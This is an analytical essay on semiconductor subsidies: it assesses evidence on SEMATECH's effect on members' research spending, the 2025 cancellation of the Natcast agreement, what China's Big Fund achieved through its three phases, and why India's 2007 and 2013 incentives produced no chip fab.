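In 1989 GAO agreed with the Congressional Budget Office that federal money for SEMATECH needed a public benefit beyond the gains to its members, such as a stronger defence or spillovers to other firms. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) looked for signs of spillovers in the members' research budgets and gave two reasons why rival companies might join such a body.

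Under the "commitment" hypothesis, each firm spends too little on research that its rivals can copy, because it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. By joining SEMATECH, the firms commit one another to doing more of this research. But any member could leave at two years' notice and let the others pay. A subsidy helps to keep the group together, and the public gains research that nobody would otherwise have done.

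Under the "sharing" hypothesis, each firm was already doing the same research separately. A consortium lets them do it once and share the cost. That saves them money, so they have good reason to form one without public help.

| | Commitment | Sharing | Irwin and Klenow's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' total research spending | Rises by up to 1% of sales | Falls | Fell by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales |
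| Members' profits | Rise after a year or more | Rise at once, by the amount saved | Rose by 5% to 7% of sales |
| Members' productivity growth | Faster than other firms' | No change | Too erratic to tell |

Under the sharing hypothesis, members can spend less on research because SEMATECH's research replaces some of their own. If fourteen members of equal size each pay 1% of sales and the government matches their dues, SEMATECH does research worth 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar of that research replaces θ dollars of a member's own, the member can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales. After its 1% dues, its total research spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales.

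Irwin and Klenow used 689 annual accounts from 71 American firms, covering 1970 to 1993. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members, because the others, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, mainly sold products other than chips. They compared the share of sales that members and non-members spent on research, adjusting for each firm's usual level, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide conditions that year.

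SEMATECH reduced members' research spending by an estimated 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales relative to other firms. Members' average spending still rose, from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. In 1991 the members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of products and spent $2.2 billion on research. At a middle estimate of 1.4 points, they would have spent about $300 million more without SEMATECH, so the consortium cut the industry's research spending by about 9%.

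A fall of 1.4 points implies that 28θ is 2.4 and θ is about 0.09. Each dollar that SEMATECH spent replaced only about nine cents of a member's own research, but the dues still saved members money because each dollar of dues brought $28 of research, which replaced $2.40 of a member's own spending. Without the government's half, a dollar of dues would have brought $14 of research and replaced $1.20. The consortium would then just have paid for itself, which supports Irwin and Klenow's view that it did not need a subsidy.

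Irwin and Klenow also asked all fourteen current and past members about their research budgets, but only five answered. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total spending and two that it had let them spend less, so none reported the increase that the commitment hypothesis predicts. The profit estimates fit the sharing hypothesis less well than Irwin and Klenow suggest. If members had gained only by saving on research, their profits should have risen by one or two percent of sales, but the estimated rise was five to seven percent, so something else was probably helping them.

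### Flamm and Wang's re-examination

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. The headings for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets had been swapped. One estimate, which counted every firm equally, was published as a fall of 1.04 points but should have been 0.01 points. The version that gave larger firms more weight still showed a fall of about 1.5 points, so the evidence for a fall comes mostly from the biggest companies.

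The comparison group was also odd, because 12 of the 71 firms did not make chips at all and 11 made only single components such as transistors. All six members belonged to a group of 11 companies that made a broad range of chips. When Flamm and Wang compared members only with similar broad producers, the weighted estimate was still a fall of about 1.3 points but was no longer statistically significant. Adding the more specialised chipmakers brought the fall back to 1.5 points and made it significant again.

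They then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but the margins of error became enormous instead of shrinking. Depending on which firms they compared and how they weighted them, the estimated effect of membership ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of more than six. They suspect that the effect changed from year to year, since SEMATECH started slowly and then changed what it did, so an average over its whole life may not mean much.

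Their objection to the reasoning matters more than the errors, because better data would not resolve it. Suppose two firms must each spend $90 million on the same groundwork and then $40 million on their own product, which will earn each of them $120 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the groundwork, each spends $85 million and gains $35 million. Sharing raises their combined research spending from nothing to $170 million, even without knowledge spillovers. Commitment can also lower spending. When little of a firm's research helps its rivals, much of the payoff comes from taking their customers, so companies that set their budgets together may agree to do less research.

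A fall in research spending is therefore a poor guide to whether a consortium is useful. If fourteen firms stop repeating one another's experiments, they spend less and still learn as much. Irwin and Klenow agree, but Flamm and Wang reject the further claim that pure sharing leaves no case for a subsidy. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out in 1962 that an inventor usually cannot charge every user the full value of an invention. Research worth doing for society may therefore look unprofitable even to a company that keeps all its secrets. Arrow's point is fair, but it applies to research in any industry and gives no particular reason to subsidize chips.

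Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that this does not show whether the subsidy was justified. They are certain only that many members found the consortium worthwhile, because they kept paying for it.

### What the members were willing to pay

SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up federal money, and the funding ended in fiscal year 1996. Its members then paid more than they had before. They also began to admit foreign companies, and International SEMATECH, which replaced SEMATECH in 1999, had eight American and five foreign members. Admitting foreign companies was probably good for research, but Congress had funded SEMATECH to help the American chip industry.

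Members had been reporting good returns for some time. Intel believed that better yields and efficiency had saved it $200 million to $300 million, while it paid about $17 million a year. Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated the members' rate of return on a sample of projects and judged the consortium favourably. But their sample included only projects SEMATECH had completed by April 1993, which excludes any it abandoned, and they did not estimate the return to the country.

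John Horrigan's study of share prices, which Flamm and Wang summarise, comes closer to measuring the public benefit. When SEMATECH announced technical results, shares rose in members that made both chips and computers, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved in members that mainly sold chips. Some non-members' shares seem to have risen too. Cheaper and better chips may thus have helped chip buyers more than chipmakers, which would be a reason for taxpayers to contribute.

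SEMATECH passed John Stuart Mill's test, since it outlived its subsidy. The federal money, up to $800 million over eight years, probably gave the consortium time to prove its worth. Companies paid the full cost in 1997, but they seem unlikely to have done so in the first few years. The members quarrelled a great deal at first, nobody knew whether American rivals could work together, and three companies left even while the government was paying half. The benefit of the last few years of subsidy is much harder to see, and that money may only have saved the members an expense. GAO complained in 1992 that the government had never set criteria for stopping. SEMATECH officials suggested one possible rule, that the government should pay until one of the largest members walked out.

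### How much of the recovery was SEMATECH's?

According to CSIS, American firms' share of the world chip market rose from 43% in 1988 to 48% in 1994, while Japanese firms' share fell from 46% to 36%. (Other counts put Japan's 1988 share at just over half.) American firms gained half of the share that Japanese firms lost. Much of the rest went to Korean memory makers, whose only help from SEMATECH's members was a few early licences.

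Irwin and Klenow think that three other changes may explain most of the recovery. The dollar had fallen against the yen, which made American chips cheaper abroad. The 1986 agreement between the American and Japanese governments had raised the price of Japanese memory chips. Demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, and American firms were strong in microprocessors.

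The timing suggests that SEMATECH did not start the industry's recovery. Profits began to recover in 1988, the year SEMATECH started work, which was too soon for its research to have reached members' factories. CSIS cites an estimate that American chipmakers cut the Japanese advantage in yields from 50% in 1985 to 9% in 1991, and credits equipment that SEMATECH improved. But SEMATECH only turned to equipment in 1989, so any gains in the first four of those six years must have had other causes.

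The case for SEMATECH is strongest in toolmaking. American suppliers caught up with Japanese ones in market share by 1992. Of 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed, 23 said their relations with SEMATECH's members had improved since 1990, when the members agreed to share plans and performance data with them. Members had previously guarded trade secrets that turned out to be the same across companies. SEMATECH also set common methods for testing equipment, which saved suppliers from customising each machine. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) judge in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that these more modest aims produced real results after the original ones had proved hard to achieve.

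SEMATECH only partly met its original goal. In 1992 it was on course to show that it could make advanced chips using only American equipment. GAO called this parity with Japan in equipment, not the leadership SEMATECH had promised. Japanese firms still had better yields and lower costs.

American chipmakers would probably have regained the lead without SEMATECH, because their best products depended least on its help. American toolmakers would probably have been weaker, though, and chipmakers elsewhere would have had fewer good machines to choose from. CSIS compares the recovery to a three-legged stool of joint research, trade policy and companies' own investment, and calls it pointless to ask which matters most. That would be right only if the recovery had needed all three.

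### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $11 billion for research, in addition to a larger sum for factories. The law's main research body, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, borrowed a good deal from SEMATECH. It was to be a consortium of government and industry, with shared facilities where companies, universities and federal laboratories could try out new processes. Because SEMATECH had failed to build a supply chain from American firms alone, planners also allowed for partners from friendly countries.

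The new centre had a much wider remit, which included chip design, packaging, training workers and investing in start-ups. Its planners expected it to support itself eventually. CSIS thought five years was far too short for this, noting that imec, a Belgian research centre that many in the industry admire, still gets a quarter of its budget from the state after 40 years.

Commerce Department officials had helped set up a non-profit company, Natcast, to run the centre. On 16 January 2025, four days before the government changed, they promised it up to $7.4 billion. On 25 August the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, declared the agreement void. The department argued that the previous administration had broken a law that forbids agencies from creating corporations without permission from Congress. According to Goetzel, Natcast had two weeks' notice.

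SEMATECH avoided this problem because its members founded it four months before Congress approved any money, and they always paid about half the cost. Natcast got nearly all its money from the agreement that Lutnick cancelled, so it had no group of paying members to keep it going.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, took over the centre. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, reports that the government cancelled three planned research facilities, including one in Albany, New York, that was to receive up to $825 million. The agency instead invited proposals of at least $10 million each, with a deadline of September 2029, and urged applicants to offer taxpayers a financial return. Two former officials expected the money to go to product development at private companies in exchange for shares. That would leave little of SEMATECH's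 design, in which rivals worked on shared problems. Another former official expected many companies to stay away after spending years helping to plan a centre that the government then closed.

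## What has China's Big Fund achieved for its money?

American officials who want shares in return for research money are adopting a method that China has used on a much larger scale since 2014. China's Big Fund, officially the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, has raised about 687 billion yuan in three phases to buy stakes in chip companies. It has helped SMIC, China's largest foundry, and two new memory makers expand. But China has missed its targets for making its own chips, and two men who ran the fund are awaiting trial.

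### Before the fund

Goldberg and colleagues trace Chinese state support for chips back to the 1960s. From the 1980s, officials looked for foreign partners who would bring technology. Project 908, in the 1990s, took so long to approve and build that its plant in Wuxi was out of date when it opened. Project 909 created Hua Hong, which began by making memory chips with Japan's NEC and later became a foundry. SMIC, which a former Texas Instruments engineer founded in Shanghai in 2000, did better but stayed years behind TSMC. Goldberg and colleagues favour the political scientist John Minnich's explanation that China could not demand chip technology in return for access to its market, as it did with cars, because until the 2010s it assembled electronics mainly for export and bought few of the finished products itself. China's home market was much larger by the time the Big Fund started.

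### How the fund invests

The finance ministry owns the largest share of the fund, alongside the investment arm of China Development Bank, the state tobacco company and other state bodies. In the first two phases a separate management company, Sino IC Capital, chose most of the investments. The fund usually buys a minority of a company's shares and leaves its managers in charge. It also plans to sell those shares. Phase I was to spend about five years investing and the next five selling, with another five to finish.

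The fund's accounts show only part of the public money at risk. Local governments invest alongside it, and METI put the budgets of their chip funds at about 333 billion yuan in 2017, or 2.4 yuan for every yuan in Phase I. Suppose a fab costs 100 billion yuan, state banks lend half of it, the fund buys a fifth of the shares, and local governments buy the rest. If the fab becomes worthless, the fund loses 10 billion yuan, the local governments lose 40 billion and the banks lose 50 billion.

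The sums below come from China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), and the targets from TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

| Phase | Year | Capital | Main targets | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | Fabs, with some design, packaging and equipment | Selling |
| II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Fabs again, including memory, and more suppliers | Investing and selling |
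| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Equipment and materials, advanced packaging, AI chips | Investing |

Phase I backed 23 companies, including SMIC, Hua Hong and YMTC, a flash memory maker in Wuhan. Phase II started after the United States began restricting sales to Chinese technology companies. It spread more money among suppliers, but its largest single investment was US$1.5 billion for SMIC.

Phase III has turned away from ordinary fabs. It has put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, whose machines bond stacked memory chips together, and bought stakes in several AI chip designers. It also paid 300 million yuan for 31.58% of a vehicle that VeriSilicon, a chip designer, used to take over a display-chip maker. Together these two sums are about 0.2% of Phase III's capital. TrendForce does not give prices for some other deals, but the start looks slow for a fund of this size. One reason may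 be that toolmakers and chip designers need far less money than fabs. Investors quoted by China Policy also expect the managers to be more careful after the arrests of their predecessors.

### Wuhan HSMC

The best-known failure of the period, Wuhan HSMC, was not a Big Fund project. Founded in 2017, it planned to spend 128 billion yuan on a foundry that would reach 7 nanometres. A private company held 90% of the shares but paid in almost none of the capital it had promised, and a Wuhan district government held the other 10%. HSMC hired a former head of research at TSMC as chief executive and bought an ASML lithography machine, which it then pledged to a local bank for a loan. In 2020 the district reported that the project had absorbed about 15 billion yuan and might stall for lack of money. Early the next year the company, which had not made any chips, told its staff to leave.

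Fortune (2024) discusses Wuhan HSMC among the scandals that accompanied the Big Fund, but the Big Fund owned no part of it. The district, the bank and unpaid building contractors bore the losses. The case shows how the national policy could lead to waste even where the fund did not invest. Beijing had made chips a priority, local officials wanted a project of their own, and nobody made the private partner pay first.

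### Tsinghua Unigroup

Tsinghua Unigroup, a company linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing, lost far more. Its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, bought chip companies at home and abroad, and in 2015 Unigroup tried to buy Micron for $23 billion. According to *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025), Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019. Zhao funded much of this growth with short-term debt, although chip investments take years to return anything. Lenders had counted on the university's support and became wary when it began to withdraw in 2018. From March 2019, Unigroup could not sell new bonds. It defaulted in November 2020 and entered bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021.

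*The Purges That Upended China's Semiconductor Industry*, a late-2022 essay in American Affairs, overstates the Big Fund's part when it describes the fund as having given Zhao a blank cheque. Unigroup made one of its biggest purchases, two phone-chip designers for 16.2 billion yuan, in 2013, before the fund existed, and debt to other lenders brought the group down. The fund invested in businesses within the group, including YMTC and the phone-chip company UNISOC, which Unigroup had formed by merging the two designers. YMTC and UNISOC both survived the default. Unigroup's old owners, a university holding company and Zhao's own firm, gave up all their shares, and its creditors had to accept the terms of the restructuring.

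In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave Zhao a death sentence with a two-year reprieve and confiscated all his property. The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence* reports that he will serve life in prison unless he commits further crimes in those two years. Zhao had passed property and profitable business to an associate, and the court put the damage at about 1.4 billion yuan. That is less than 0.5% of Unigroup's assets at their peak, so it cannot explain the collapse. With the same debts, Unigroup would probably have defaulted under an honest chairman too.

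### The fund's own scandal

In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating Ding Wenwu, who headed the fund, and Lu Jun, who had run its management company. The South China Morning Post compared the case to the Hanxin scandal of 2006, when China's first supposedly home-grown chip turned out to be a fake. By March 2023, TechNode (2023) reported, the investigation had expanded to six more senior figures. Prosecutors indicted Lu for bribery in March 2024. According to China Policy, he and Ding were still awaiting trial in early 2026.

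Nobody has published what the fund lost through corruption. Bribes may be the smaller part of the loss, since an official who takes money to approve a stake may also approve a bad company or overpay for a good one. The management company earned fees whether or not the investments succeeded, and its staff were investing other people's money. Both are normal in private funds, but private investors can refuse to join the next fund. After the arrests, the Chinese state set up a third phase slightly larger than the first two combined.

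Harjani (2024), in *Institutional Challenges for China's Chip Industry*, argues that such cases come from the way China is governed. Ministries and local governments with competing interests divide up the money, and much of it goes to "paper tigers", companies whose technology is weaker than their reputation. Unigroup and Wuhan HSMC fit this description well. Harjani also blames the state for playing a larger role in China than in Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan fits this argument poorly, because its government paid for the first pilot plant and founded both UMC and TSMC. The Taiwanese state did much the same as the Chinese one, but on a smaller scale and with one laboratory in charge instead of dozens of local governments.

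### SMIC and the memory makers

Some of the fund's big companies had real technical ability. In 2023 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, released a phone whose processor SMIC had made at about 7 nanometres, a node that TSMC had reached five years earlier. Late in 2025 Huawei released a chip made with a denser SMIC process, though it was still short of true 5 nanometres. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it has to expose some layers several times, which costs more and makes defects more likely on each wafer.

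SMIC does not publish yields for these processes. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. If so, SMIC had roughly halved the cost of a working chip in a year.

The fund's stake in SMIC grew in June 2026, when SMIC bought the 49% of its Beijing subsidiary that it did not already own. SMIC paid the five sellers, including the fund, with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The price implies that the whole subsidiary is worth about 83 billion yuan, which suggests that the fund's investment there has gained value. But the fund received shares rather than cash, so its profit depends on the price at which it sells them.

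China had almost no memory industry in 2016, when YMTC started in Wuhan and the DRAM maker CXMT started in Hefei. TrendForce reports that the Big Fund's first two phases own about 23% of YMTC and that Phase II directly owns nearly 9% of CXMT. By 2025 CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with roughly 4% of sales. That is real progress, but Samsung had 5.6% of the memory market five years after it chose to make DRAMs, without a fund of this kind.

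Both memory makers are now seeking money from other investors. CXMT applied at the end of 2025 to raise 29.5 billion yuan by selling shares in Shanghai, and by August 2026 TrendForce described both companies as tapping capital markets. A listing is a better test than another state investment because outside buyers can refuse, but it is still imperfect because investors who expect the state to rescue a company will pay more for its shares.

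The fund also owns part of several suppliers, including the toolmaker NAURA and Empyrean, which sells chip-design software. In 2014, Chinese fabs had few local alternatives to foreign tools. They now have local suppliers for many steps, though not for advanced lithography. The fund's effect is harder to judge here than in memory, because toolmakers need customers as well as investment.

### Selling up

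The fund began selling a series of stakes early in 2026. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) attributes the sales to the planned exit of the older phases. The fund said it would sell up to 2% of Anlogic, a chip designer, and up to 3% of Shanghai Siltronic, a wafer maker in which it held 15.49%. In September it planned to sell up to 1% of Empyrean, of which it held 6.97%, according to Yicai's *华大九天：国家集成电路产业投资基金拟减持不超1%股份* (2026).

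National Business Daily's *芯原股份，遭国家大基金减持！* (2026) reports that Phase I sold 494,700 VeriSilicon shares on 31 August, cutting its holding from 5.09% to 5.00%. At the next day's closing price, the shares it sold were worth about 95 million yuan and the remaining stake about 5.1 billion, nearly 4% of all the money Phase I raised. VeriSilicon lost 612 million yuan in the first half of 2026, so its share price depends on hopes for its AI chip business. The fund could hardly sell the remaining stake quickly without pushing the price down.

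The fund does not publish its overall return, and its failures are much less visible than its successes because many of the failures never reached the stock market.

The state is moving its money from one part of the industry to another. Phase III is new and has nearly all of its money left to invest. One of its vehicles invested alongside VeriSilicon in the display-chip takeover while Phase I was preparing to sell its VeriSilicon shares. China Policy, summarising Caixin, reads the Big Fund's share sales as a sign that a decade of subsidies is ending and companies must now manage without them, but that seems wrong, or at least premature.

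### Self-sufficiency and profit

The Big Fund could make a profit while China still depended on foreign chips. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* gives the official self-sufficiency targets as 40% in 2020 and 70% in 2025. The market researcher IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16% of the chips the country used in 2020, by value. Foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix owned many of those factories, and Chinese companies made only about 6% of the chips used. Later estimates are higher, but none comes near 70%.

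The self-sufficiency target was a poor guide for investors in any case. It gives a cheap chip that any of a dozen countries could supply the same weight as one that only TSMC can make. It also ignores where a fab's machines come from. A Shanghai fab that runs on American and Dutch tools counts toward self-sufficiency, but a foreign government can cut off its spare parts. Phase III's choice of equipment, materials and AI chips comes closer to matching the products that China fears losing, as a security argument requires.

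The fund's two aims, profit and self-sufficiency, can also conflict. A stake in a designer of ordinary chips may earn a good return without making China more self-sufficient, while a toolmaker might lose money for 15 years and still be worth owning. Managers who have to show a profit will prefer the chip designer, but without that requirement it is hard to tell a patient investment from a bad one. Selling a successful stake does not harm self-sufficiency, however, since a company such as Shanghai Siltronic makes the same wafers whoever owns its shares.

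### How much has China spent?

Estimates of the fund's size vary by source. TechNode gives Phase I's registered capital as 98.7 billion yuan and the total it raised as 138.7 billion. Goldberg and colleagues list the fund as a $47 billion policy from 2014, which matches the first two phases combined at recent exchange rates.

State money also reaches the chip industry through other funds. The state insurer China Life was reported to be setting up a chip fund worth US$737 million (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). A group of chip companies reportedly launched their own fund of 3.91 billion yuan in June 2026 (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). If any of those companies invested money from the Big Fund, adding the funds together would count that money twice.

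The bigger problem is deciding how much of a state investment is a subsidy. Suppose the fund buys shares for 1 billion yuan and sells them ten years later for 1.5 billion. If a private investor would have required a return of 5% a year, the company received a subsidy worth about 80 million yuan at the time of purchase. At 10%, the subsidy was about 420 million. An analyst who counts public spending may count the whole billion as a subsidy, while one who counts only grants will count none of it. Three well-known studies differ in much this way.

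| Study | What it counts | Main omission | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| METI, 2009–17 | Government subsidies to Chinese chip companies | Money from the Big Fund and local funds | 1.3–4.1% of sales, 2.5% on average |
| OECD, 2014–18 | Grants, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap equity at 21 large firms | Unlisted and failed companies | Large support for several firms, mostly cheap equity |
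| Goldberg and colleagues, 2010–22 | Full value of announced programmes, plus an outside estimate of provincial spending | Older policies still in force | $42 per $1,000 of GDP, against $51 in South Korea |

METI's ratio understates total support. The ministry notes that the fund's investments in the companies studied were larger than the subsidies, so counting them in full would more than double the amount. The OECD's method counts equity provided on below-market terms, but because it relies on each company's yearly profits, it may make the fund look worse than it is. Neither study would include Wuhan HSMC.

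Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's support is not exceptional for the size of its market, and their estimate of production subsidies from foundry prices supports this. Their spending figures are weaker evidence than they look. They put China's spending at $42 per $1,000 of GDP, or about $500 billion in a $12 trillion economy, but the Big Fund accounts for only $47 billion of that. Nearly all the rest is provincial spending as estimated by a Chinese research firm. Goldberg and colleagues warn that they do not know how the firm made its estimate, or whether it already includes the Big Fund. If the provinces spent half as much, China's figure would fall to about $23 per $1,000 of GDP.

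The Korean figure is just as fragile. About $72 billion of Korea's roughly $77 billion comes from a single entry, the Korean New Deal of 2021, which counts money the government announced, whether or not it was spent. Without that entry, Korea's support falls below $4 per $1,000 of GDP. The comparison is good evidence that China is not the only large spender, but it is not enough to determine whether China spends more than others relative to the size of its economy.

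### Did export controls do more than the fund?

Some people argue that American export controls have done more for Chinese chip suppliers than the Big Fund has. The fund could finance toolmakers but could not make chipmakers such as SMIC buy their tools. A bad machine can ruin thousands of wafers, so fab managers had good reason to keep buying proven foreign equipment. Once the United States barred some of that equipment, Chinese fabs had to try local machines, and local toolmakers gained the experience they needed to cut costs.

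The state of the industry before the controls supports this view. Around the end of Phase I, China had about 1% of the world market for chipmaking tools and less than 1% for design software, according to figures cited by Goldberg and colleagues. After five years, the fund had changed little in either field.

But American export controls were loose at first. Harjani reports that the American government approved 94% of licence applications involving blacklisted Chinese firms in 2020, 88% in 2021 and nearly 70% in 2022. Broad controls on chipmaking equipment came only in October 2022, so they explain little of what Chinese companies had achieved by then. YMTC was already making flash memory that Apple was reportedly considering for its phones. The company had probably learned something if it could interest Apple, though the essay in American Affairs dismissed those reports as a nonevent. In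 December 2022 the United States put YMTC on its trade blacklist, and Fortune describes the company as derailed. Its captive home market did little to make up for losing foreign tools and the chance to supply Apple.

DRAM is the clearest evidence against the argument. American rules do not stop Samsung or SK Hynix from selling ordinary memory in China, so CXMT's customers have always been able to buy elsewhere. CXMT grew because the state and its other investors paid for fabs that lost money for years.

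The argument is stronger for chipmaking tools, although the Chinese state has had to push domestic purchases there too. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Officials would not have needed this rule if export controls alone had forced fabs to buy Chinese tools. The rule also makes the effect of the controls hard to measure, because both push sales towards the same toolmakers. A researcher could compare machines that foreign firms may still sell to China with those they may not, but the rule covers both.

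AI chips are a similar case. About 90% of the 15.1 billion yuan of orders that VeriSilicon signed between January and mid-August 2026 were for AI computing. Some of its customers presumably want their own chips because they cannot buy the best American ones. But large American technology companies also design their own AI chips, so export controls cannot explain all of that demand.

On this evidence, the export controls probably did more than the fund to create demand for Chinese tools and AI chips, while the fund did more for memory. The controls also helped companies that already existed. Partly because of earlier state investment, Chinese toolmakers were already in production when their chance came in 2022, as Samsung was when memory ran short in 1988. But their new customers had little choice, so the toolmakers' rising sales are weaker evidence of quality than Samsung's exports were.

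## Why did India's 2007 and 2013 policies produce no chip plant?

India offered to pay part of the cost of a fab once a private sponsor had raised the rest, and between 2007 and 2018 no sponsor did. China, by contrast, put money into plants while they were being built. India's treasury lost very little, but in 2020 the government told parliament that the country still had no commercial chip plant.

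### From Mohali to SemIndia

India's state-owned Semiconductor Complex began making chips at Mohali, near Chandigarh, in 1983, four years before TSMC was founded. A fire stopped production in 1989. The site later became a government laboratory, which still makes chips for users such as the space programme.

Shaastra's *Time to chip in* (2021) lists about a dozen later plans that failed. In the mid-1990s Texas Instruments offered to pay half the cost of a fab if the government paid the other half, but the government did not accept. Motorola, STMicroelectronics and Matsushita later considered investing in the Mohali plant. The companies gave up because they saw little demand for chips in India and officials took too long to choose between them.

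The most promising plan came from SemIndia, a company formed by Indian expatriates in the United States. It proposed a $3 billion fab in Hyderabad using technology from the American chipmaker AMD, and laid a foundation stone in 2006. But it never secured firm commitments for all its funding. According to the newspaper DNA, its three-year agreement with AMD expired while it was still looking for money, and it dropped the fab in favour of a $75 million packaging plant.

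An online post in 2026 blamed customs officers for the failure, saying they had held SemIndia's machines at the port until the company sent them back. Business Today's *Did customs delays sink India's 2005 AMD semiconductor project?* (2026) reports that India's electronics minister replied that the government had learnt from past attempts. The post's claim is doubtful because SemIndia could not finance a fab, so it is unlikely to have bought the machines for one. Any equipment stuck at a port was probably for the packaging plant.

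### The 2007 package

In March 2007 the government offered to pay 20% of the capital cost of a fab in a special economic zone and 25% elsewhere. To qualify, a fab had to cost at least 25 billion rupees, then about $600 million, according to *Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Sector* (2007), an answer to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament. The government took another six months to issue detailed guidelines. Days before they appeared, Intel blamed government delays for its decision to pass over India, according to domain-b's *Govt outlines fiscal package for chip making, nanotech, displays, drives* (2007).

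The package also covered displays and solar cells. Solar cells are also made of silicon, but they don't have a chip's fine patterns, so a solar factory is much easier to build than a fab. Of the first seven proposals, five were for solar power and one was for display panels. The seventh, from the oil group Reliance, was for a chip fab costing 185 billion rupees (domain-b's *Investment in semiconductors attract proposals worth Rs65,000 crore* (2008)). Reliance had not yet chosen among four possible sites, and by February 2009 it had shelved the plan because of the financial crisis, according to D'Monte's *Dreams of Indian fabs fading away*.

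By August 2010 the government had received 26 applications and approved 13 in principle, and all 13 were for solar power (the Lok Sabha's *Semi-Conductor Policy* (2010)). Only two of the 26 applications were for chip fabs, from Videocon and Moser Baer, neither of which was a chipmaker.

The rules also kept out smaller projects. A packaging plant had to cost at least 10 billion rupees to qualify, although companies typically needed to spend only 2.5 billion, an industry analyst says in EximGuru's *Firms Get Time till Dec to Avail of Semiconductor Policy Incentives* (2010). The policy thus discouraged the kind of plant that India has since built.

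### Two letters of intent

In April 2011 the cabinet set up an expert committee to find investors and technology and to recommend how much help each project needed. *Semiconductor fab* (Ajay Kumar, 2023) describes more than two years of talks with practically every major fab company. Two groups came forward, neither led by a chipmaker. The first cost estimates below come from Press Release Watch (2013), which copied the official announcement, and the later ones come from the Lok Sabha's *Chip Manufacturing Facility* (2015).

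| | Jaiprakash group | Hindustan SMC group |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Jaiprakash Associates, an infrastructure company | Hindustan SMC, a start-up |
| Technology partners | IBM and Tower, an Israeli foundry | STMicroelectronics and Silterra, a Malaysian foundry |
| Site | Uttar Pradesh | Gujarat |
| Planned nodes | 90 to 28 nanometres | 90 to 22 nanometres |
| Cost estimate, September 2013 | 263 billion rupees | 253 billion rupees |
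| Cost estimate, February 2014 | 344 billion rupees | 290 billion rupees |

On 19 March 2014 the government sent each group a letter of intent offering a quarter of the capital cost, an interest-free loan of about 51 billion rupees and several tax breaks. In return, each group had to submit a detailed project report and other documents to prove its commitment. Both sent incomplete reports and repeatedly asked for more time, which the committee granted (Lok Sabha, *FAB Manufacturing Facility*, 2016).

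Jaiprakash withdrew on 2 March 2016. In June, Hindustan SMC's founder told Reuters that his group had commitments for only 40% of the money, that its estimates of demand had been wrong, and that the plant would have to wait until 2020 (Sharma, 2016, *India dials back chip ambitions as investors spurn plant funding*). Two months later the committee decided it was worthwhile to give him more time. The government cancelled his letter on 20 April 2018, seven years after the cabinet had set up the committee. A general scheme with the same 25% subsidy stayed open to other companies until the end of 2018, but nobody applied to build a fab (Lok Sabha, 2019, *Chip Manufacturing*).

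### What the failure cost

India lost little money because all the support it promised depended on sponsors securing their own funding. Applicants under the 2007 package had to reach financial closure before the government would approve any payment. Neither group met the conditions in the 2014 letters, so the government never owed them the subsidies and loans. The district that backed Wuhan HSMC set no such condition and lost money.

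On the net-benefit test, India may well have been better off without the two planned fabs. They would have received about 159 billion rupees in grants and 102 billion in loans, or $4.2 billion in all, and much of that might have been wasted. In 2014 a Jaiprakash executive expected a fab to need seven to ten years to break even with the incentives, according to Business Today's *Chip manufacturing business set to gain traction in India*. Profits were also thin at China's SMIC, an established foundry, which made only $23 million on sales of $1.7 billion in 2012.

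India mainly lost time, because officials waited four years for documents from sponsors who had no money. A firm deadline would have settled the matter by 2015. Meanwhile, India gained none of the engineers and suppliers that a working plant would have trained. In 2026, imports still met 90–95% of its demand for chips, according to *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), by the government think tank NITI Aayog.

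### Which explanations hold up?

Jaiprakash blamed the exchange rate, because the dollar had risen about 12% against the rupee in two years. This would have added only about 41 billion rupees to the cost, even if the group had to pay for everything in dollars. The group had carried on when the estimate rose by 81 billion rupees in the five months before the letter. A weaker rupee would also have raised the fab's revenue in rupees, since chips sell in dollars.

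Globes (2016), an Israeli newspaper, blames the government's slowness and reports that the letters of intent, due by March 2012, came two years late. But after March 2014 the sponsors themselves asked for the delays. By 2016 investors doubted a plan for 22 nanometres because the leading firms had moved on to 14. The older technology cannot have been decisive either, since Tata, an Indian conglomerate, now plans to start its own fab at 28 nanometres.

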